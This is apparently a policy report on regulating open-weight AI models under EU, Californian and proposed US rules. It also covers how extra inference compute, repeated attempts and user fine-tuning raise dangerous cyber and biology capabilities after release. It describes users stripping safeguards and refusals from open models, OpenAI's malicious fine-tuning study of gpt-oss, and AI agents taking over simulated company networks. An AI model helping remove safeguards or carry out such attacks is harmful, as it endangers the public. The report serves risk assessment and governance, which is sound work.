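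Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 fall on different sides of the compute threshold. Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Yet Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on the test of dangerous biology described earlier. The presumption does not apply to such a model, though the European Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk.

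### Which licences qualify in Europe

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on these provisions that define "free and open-source" strictly. Users must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without payment or substantial restrictions. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain number of users. A licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

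The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 and the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss easily meet the guidelines' licence requirements. Meta's licence for Llama 4 fails because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. The guidelines rule out any threshold based on the number of users, even one that few companies reach, so Meta cannot claim the exemption for Llama 4 even below the level of systemic risk.

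Charging money can also disqualify a model. A provider that requires users to buy its technical support to get access has not released the model freely. A provider may still sell optional support or hosting to people who could instead download the model and run it themselves.

### Relief from single duties

California nearly enacted a different arrangement in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-weight developers objected to early versions because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill, and the version the legislature passed defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". A developer with published weights would have had to shut down only its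 own servers.

SB 1047 dropped one impossible duty and applied the others in full. Before training, the developer had to adopt a written safety protocol and protect the model against theft and tampering. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill forbade release if that risk was unreasonable. In the protocol, the developer also had to consider what other people could do by modifying the model after release, which made the assessment more demanding for a developer that planned to publish the weights.

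Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its thresholds, which singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. We can therefore learn little from the veto about the treatment of open weights.

The FRONTIER Act similarly adjusts one duty. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer protects "nonpublic" model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Without the word "nonpublic", the bill would require a company to protect weights it had already published. The duty still applies in full before publication, when theft would do the most damage.

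The bill's clause on substantial modifications could instead add to open-weight developers' duties. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified model. The bill lists releasing a model weight as an example of a substantial modification, but a release counts only if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the detailed criteria. If those criteria treated every release of weights as substantial, open-weight developers would face an extra reporting duty just as they lose control of the model.

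The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to, or modification of, the weights of a frontier model, but omits the word "nonpublic". If a developer publishes its weights under a licence that forbids users to remove the safeguards, and someone removes them, then on a literal reading the developer must report an unauthorised modification within 72 hours. Users have stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models, so the department could receive a great many reports of a practice it already knows about. A developer with a permissive licence would not have to report the same modification, because its licence allows it.

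The bill also touches on marginal risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that the public can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not use that exclusion to dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's downloadable model already gives it. But another part of the same definition counts help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. The two phrases imply different baselines, and the sponsors should choose one.

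### Exemption by size

A size-based exemption applies whether or not a developer releases its weights. B, with $30 million of revenue and a model below 10²⁶ FLOP, would also be exempt from the FRONTIER Act if it kept its weights secret. In practice, the exemption matters more to open-weight developers, who earn little from the models they give away.

Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the White House framework. These companies may be small, but the reported reason for leaving them out is their models' capabilities. The reported definition would cover a tiny firm that built a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities, but a revenue threshold would exempt it.

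### A company with open and closed models

OpenAI sells closed models and has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so labeling the company "open-weight" or "closed" doesn't determine which of its models should be exempt. The White House framework and the EU AI Act avoid this problem by exempting models rather than companies. Astra went to the government for review as a closed model, but a future version of gpt-oss would not have to. An exemption for companies that publish weights would be easy to abuse, because a laboratory could release one small model to exempt its most powerful closed models from testing.

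The FRONTIER Act assigns tiers to companies, but a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate assumed for B, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the bill's threshold. A very large developer could therefore publish such a model without assessing it under the framework, even if much of the model's capability was distilled from the developer's larger models.

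### A model sold first and published later

Some developers offer a model as a service and publish the weights months later, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Under the reported White House definition, such a model would be covered at its first release, because it is closed, and nothing would require a second review when the weights were published. But the first review may have relied on filters and monitoring that users of the published model can remove. It is also unclear how officials would treat a developer who promised at launch to publish the weights in six months. If the promise made the model "open", companies could avoid review by announcing a publication date and later postponing it.

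The FRONTIER Act handles this case better, because publishing the weights can count as a substantial modification and require a new report. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further and proposes an independent risk evaluation just before the open release. Laboratories that want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, and each version would have to pass the evaluation first. The evaluator could then test the weights that users will receive, without the filters that the company runs around its own service.

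### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A leaked model is as useful as a published one to a person planning misuse, but it is still legally closed because nobody has permission to download a stolen copy. A leak should not earn the developer an exemption, because poor security would then reduce its duties.

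European law handles stolen weights correctly, because it exempts only models released under an open licence. The FRONTIER Act treats theft of the weights as a critical safety incident, but the word "nonpublic" is again ambiguous. Once stolen files are on the internet, a developer could argue that they are public and that it no longer has to protect the originals. The better reading is that "nonpublic" covers whatever the developer has not chosen to publish, though the bill does not define the word.

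A model can also leak before its first report is due. Under the bill, giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. If an evaluator's copy leaked, the weights could circulate before the developer had published anything about the model's risks. The developer would have to report the leak, but that report would not replace test results.

### A restrictive licence

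A model with a non-commercial licence does not qualify for the European exemption, even though anyone can download it. Whether such a model should count as open depends on the purpose of the exemption. Europe excuses providers from preparing documents partly to reward them for sharing, and a provider that forbids commercial use has shared less. The licence should matter little in a testing rule, because malicious users ignore it. If a government tied a testing exemption to the licence, two equally dangerous downloadable models could fall under different rules because their developers had chosen different terms.

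The terms in the White House framework may be even less precise. Axios described the covered models as "closed-source", but most open-weight developers withhold their training code and data. Taken literally, the term would cover DeepSeek's and OpenAI's downloadable models, which contradicts the reports that open-weight models are exempt. If the framework itself uses the term, defining it by whether the public can download the weights would remove the ambiguity.

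### A firm that retrains someone else's model

In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original censored in line with Chinese rules, and published the result. Retraining can also make a model more dangerous. The original developer never sees the new version, and the firm that retrained the model did not train the original. A testing duty therefore has to treat someone as the new version's developer, or no one will be responsible for testing it.

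Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For B's model, trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 18.5 million chip-hours and cost about $37 million at the earlier prices. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the people most likely to make B's model dangerous would almost never have to evaluate the result. B would keep its duties for the original, which gives it a strong reason to test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning before it publishes the weights.

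SB 1047 would have put more of the burden on the original developer. That developer's assessment would have had to account for modified versions unless another firm had fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In that case, the other firm would have become the developer of a new covered model. Excusing open-weight developers entirely would have left no one responsible for testing most modified versions, though these developers could fairly complain about being held responsible for other people's modifications.

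The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has made a frontier model and must report on it. On another, the start-up must report only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself.

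The choice of reading also determines how far the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power reaches. An emergency order automatically extends to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model it names, but it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and retrained them independently. The Secretary could issue a separate order against that person only if the retraining had made them a frontier developer.

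## How a released model's capability grows with computing hardware

People who download a model can get more out of it than its developer's tests showed, even if they never retrain it. Before release, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and stops each attempt at a limit, usually a number of tokens. A failure may mean only that the model reached the limit before it finished, so a test on a fixed budget gives a lower bound on what the model can do under the conditions of the test. (Real targets may be harder than the test, so it is not a lower bound on the harm users could do.)

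Users of an open-weight model can pass that bound by letting the model reason longer on each attempt, making more attempts, training it further, or using hardware and methods that become cheaper or better over time. The developer controls none of these after release.

### More reasoning per attempt

An AI agent works in a loop. The model runs a command or writes some code, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each round uses tokens, so a larger token budget lets the agent explore more options and recover from more mistakes. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software around it replaces the earlier rounds with a summary.

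The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several studies of how models' results change with their token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular, in which recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluators usually allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

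Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. Each gain requires more computation than the last, but a user with more hardware can keep raising the success rate for as long as the pattern holds.

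Evaluators can afford budgets of this size. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks, the size of one AISI test suite, would cost about $3,550, compared with the roughly $110 million that Developer B spent on training in the earlier example.

Tests with small token budgets are most likely to miss a model's ability to complete long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. The institute also estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person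 12 hours, but extrapolation alone doesn't explain so large a difference.

Other subjects benefit less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Raising the token budget far above its usual level added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and about 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, rose by 0.3 points, partly because evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which grades medical advice, also rose by only 0.3 points, although its usual budget is only 16,000 tokens.

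AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack on a test machine. If so, a low score on a cyber test with a small budget is weak evidence of a real limit, while a low score on questions of medical judgement is better evidence. It is uncertain whether help with biological weapons resembles coding or medical advice in this respect, and the answer probably varies from one part of the work to another.

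### The cyber-range experiments

A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators can safely watch an attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete runs of the range. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at the token limit.

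No model that AISI tested finished the range with less than 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million tokens is generous by the standards of most published tests, but an evaluator who used it would have recorded no complete attacks by a model that finished three in ten runs with a larger budget.

Later results were stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

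Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, although the first complete runs of "Cooling Tower" suggest that the newer version was better.

More tokens do not help every model. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models' results on "The Last Ones" and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off because it could not get past the early obstacles. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, and a user of that model would probably gain more from another attempt than from a longer one.

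Open-weight models have not got as far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that, on average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

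The test range has no defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could break into a well-defended one.

### More attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of completing a task on a single attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

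1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Release tests easily miss success rates that matter at this scale. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, so the evaluator will probably record a zero. A user who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. At a success rate of p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so at 1% and $46 a run it would cost about $4,600.

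The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If a model fails because it does not know some necessary fact, it will fail again for the same reason. Suppose it has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each task in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each task would solve only about 43% of them, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

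Attempts can also affect one another. On a live network, a failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then close the gap the next attempt would have used. An attacker who looks for flaws in their own copy of the software avoids this problem because nobody sees the failures. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. A 1% success rate against 1,000 different companies gives ten break-ins on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

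The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a success. Someone with 100 answers, one of them right, and no way to tell which still has only a 1% chance of choosing correctly. In cybersecurity, the check is often automatic because the attack either opens the system or does not. In biology, testing each candidate may take weeks of laboratory work, so 99 wrong answers are a serious obstacle.

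McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps to recognize a correct answer. They let models submit many answers to the same question, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On the mathematics, medical and terminal-based tasks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

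The same researchers compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. The ten short runs scored 19 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 higher on HealthBench, but only about 3 higher on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so they apply only if the user can always tell which run succeeded. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. A user with plenty of hardware can make many long runs instead of choosing between the two.

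### Further training by users

Users can also retrain the model, so OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had at least a million dollars to spend on computing and could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

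They compared their retrained versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. Overall, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others, and it fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

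OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss was demanding by the standards of its time. Training gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million at $2 a chip-hour, and OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend a sum of the same order on retraining. It also compared the retrained gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that it had not retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But the estimate of the worst case depends on the training methods used, and a later attacker may have better ones than OpenAI's best of 2025.

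More inference compute did not change OpenAI's result in biology. On two of the tests, the researchers had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but the score did not improve. This rules out one simple way of using extra hardware, but is little evidence about long agentic work, where the model can look things up and correct itself.

Training can also turn temporary gains from inference into permanent ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Within 72 hours it was winning 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord thinks the method may not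 work as well for language models. If it did, one well-equipped group could pay for the training and publish the model, and everyone who downloaded it would get the gain at ordinary running costs.

### Cheaper hardware and better methods

A user with a fixed budget can do more each year because the price of a given level of performance is falling fast, though the exact rate is uncertain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. Another analyst estimates that the price per token falls about 82-fold a year.

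Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of running a standard group of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73. When he weighted his estimates by their statistical precision, the average was about 32,000, but it dropped to 27 when he removed one performance level that a single expensive early model had distorted. At Epoch AI's median rate, a task that costs $85 today would cost $1.70 in a year. At the slowest and fastest rates in Epoch AI's range, it would cost about $9.40 and 9 cents.

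These rates describe the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and that model changes from year to year. Much of the fall comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. The cost of running one set of weights falls more slowly, because only the chips and the software that runs the model improve. This difference hardly matters to someone who wants the capability and can also download the newer model, but a regulator who applies these rates to a single release will overestimate how quickly that model becomes cheaper to misuse.

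Better software can also make an old model more capable without retraining. For example, summaries let an agent continue past its reading limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques and regard their results as a cautious lower bound on what extra inference can achieve. Older models still tended to stop improving sooner. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the comparison levelled off at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A published model will therefore probably keep improving for some time after its release, but the gains from running it longer will shrink unless someone also retrains it.

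### The hardware for a trillion-parameter model

To run a model at a useful speed, a user normally has to hold all its weights in the chips' memory. The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, whereas the formula for training compute used only the active ones. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1.05 terabytes. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H200, hold 1,128 gigabytes. The weights fill 93% of that and leave 78 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

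If users store each parameter at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, the weights take 525 gigabytes and fit on four such chips. At 16 bits, they take 2.1 terabytes and need fifteen chips.

An ordinary laptop cannot hold such a model, but eight chips usually fit in one server. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs $16 an hour, or $384 a day. A university department, a small company or an organised criminal group could pay that, but they would also need someone who knows how to set up the system.

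Running a thousand separate copies of a model on eight chips each would take 8,000 chips and cost about $384,000 a day, or $140 million a year. Only large companies, governments and perhaps a few very rich criminal organisations could sustain that. Export controls on chips and checks on customers who rent computing are aimed at purchases of this size.

However, several agents can share one copy of the weights, and each then needs memory only for its own text. If that takes 5 gigabytes per agent, the eight chips have room for 15 agents. Sixteen chips have room for 241, because they still hold only one copy of the weights. A thousand agents would fit in the memory of 43 chips, which would cost about $2,000 a day. The agents would work more slowly because they would also share the chips' computing power, so the true requirement might be several times higher, but it would still be far below 8,000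 chips. This sharing also helps explain how a 100-million-token run can cost as little as $1.19.

Running a large open-weight model a few hundred times against one valuable target takes far less hardware than serving it to millions of customers. A regulator who expects hardware costs to protect the public should therefore ask how many agents an attack needs and how quickly they must work.

### Why training-compute thresholds age

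A training-compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a worse guide to danger each year, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some benchmarks, training a model to reason before it answers improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026 and better methods halve that requirement every two years, it will take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029. Halving every year would reduce it to 1.25 × 10²⁵, and halving every eight months to 4.4 × 10²⁴. In all three cases, a model with that capability could fall below the American threshold, and in the last it would fall below the European one as well. These rates are illustrative, but a legislator who fixes a threshold for several years is in effect assuming that the requirement will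 not fall.

Inference compute weakens the threshold further, because users can add it after the developer has finished counting compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. He cites an earlier estimate that each tenfold increase in inference compute can replace a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. Four tenfold increases could therefore replace an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, a range that includes Ord's factor of 1,000. This assumes that the exchange continues that far, and Ord acknowledges that it often stops sooner.

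Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument against benchmark data and found it weaker than it looked. He wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that relies on compute thresholds, though the views are his own. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original's performance. His example implies a smaller increase. To score 70% on a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many.

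At either rate, 10,000 times the inference would be equivalent to between 700 and 2,800 times the training compute. Ord's figure of 1,000 falls inside that range, so he and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on the rate but disagree about how far it holds. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On his reading, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would reach its ceiling long before it matched one trained with 10²⁷.

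His evidence is good for the benchmarks he used, but many of them consist of short questions. On cyber tasks, where a successful attack would do real damage, AISI's agents were often still improving at tens of millions of tokens. He also averaged the best models in each group instead of following one model as its budget grew, so differences between the models affect his curves. His comparison of the two gpt-oss models supports him more strongly. The larger one, trained with nine times as much compute, generally gained more from each extra token on the harder benchmarks. If that holds widely, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the tasks that worry governments most.

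Near a threshold, however, even a small exchange matters. Developer B's model, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just outside the FRONTIER Act. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25 to 1, users could make up the difference between that model and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using about 37% more tokens on each task. No ceiling is likely to prevent so small an increase, so the law would treat the two models differently because of a gap that users could close.

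Ord draws two opposing conclusions about open-weight models. The first is that free weights are worth less if performance depends on expensive inference, because the user still has to pay for the hardware. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), his first version of the argument, held that this would lower the importance of open-weight models, and the later version says it would do so "somewhat". The second is that a person who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as planning one attack, can spend heavily on inference for each, so more models become good enough for that purpose. The second conclusion matters more for testing duties, because they exist to prevent rare and severe harm.

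Ord would keep compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those that used the most compute. He considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, though he thinks it would make the rules harder to apply. He also considers basing duties on measured capability and requiring tests with large inference budgets. The European code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for developers to take inference compute into account.

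## The case for exemption and the objections to each premise

Anyone who wants to exempt open-weight developers from testing has to show that the tests would achieve little or cost too much. Supporters of open models made several such arguments in the summer of 2026.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

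On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, counted 25 signatories that day. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although they mostly offer closed models, and Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

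Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions". Its signatories argue that open models lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many people look for flaws. They favour evaluation and red teaming (staged attacks that expose a system's weaknesses) and never mention a duty to test, so a company could sign the letter and still accept tests before release.

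Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website that his company had never sought a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory pre-release tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend (alignment risk). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

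The fullest defence of an exemption appeared on 6 August, two days after officials told companies that the voluntary federal framework left out open-weight models. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, wrote it as an opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). Combined with the letter and with research on how far open models trail closed ones, his article yields an argument with five premises:

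1. Open models trail closed ones, so tests of closed models reveal what is coming.
2. Outsiders can examine published weights for themselves.
3. A developer cannot control copies after release, so testing the original achieves little.
4. Foreign developers are out of reach, so a duty would burden only domestic ones.
5. The costs of testing fall hardest on small developers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

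Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

Individual lags can be longer than the four-month average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released five months earlier. (The margins of error are several points wide, so a single pair proves little.) The 8-point gap is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models had the scores that open models have now. Open models may need longer than that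 to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous analyst yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, draws the same distinction. On another index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was still 9 points below the best closed model of the day.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and looked for closed models with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but AISI gives this comparison less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 the institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put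 the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

The longest recent estimate comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

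p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

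DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because the agency chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some private ones, which are harder to train for. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on its 70 hacking tasks.

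A lag in months can be converted into a difference in what models can do. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months and open models lag closed ones by L months, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open one can. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag is a factor of two. When the best closed model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the best open one can do 8-hour tasks, so both could do work that takes a skilled hacker a day.

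| Estimate | Field | Lag in months | Factor in task length, if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 | 1.7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 (V4 Pro) | General | 8 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 | 2 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | 2 to 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | 2.8 to 3.4 |

### What a test of a closed model can predict

All these estimates support the premise that closed models reach new capabilities first. But a test protects the public only if somebody can act on the result. The Straits Times reports that when Anthropic found in April 2026 that Mythos was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, it strictly limited the release. No such limit is possible when an open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, so the earlier test predicts the capability but doesn't restrict who can use it.

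Supporters of the premise can reply that a few months' warning is valuable. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. This is a good reply where preparation is fast, as when a software company uses a closed model to find and fix flaws in its own code, but a poor one for biology. Amodei points out that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines.

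The window can also be shorter than the average lag. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company, in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

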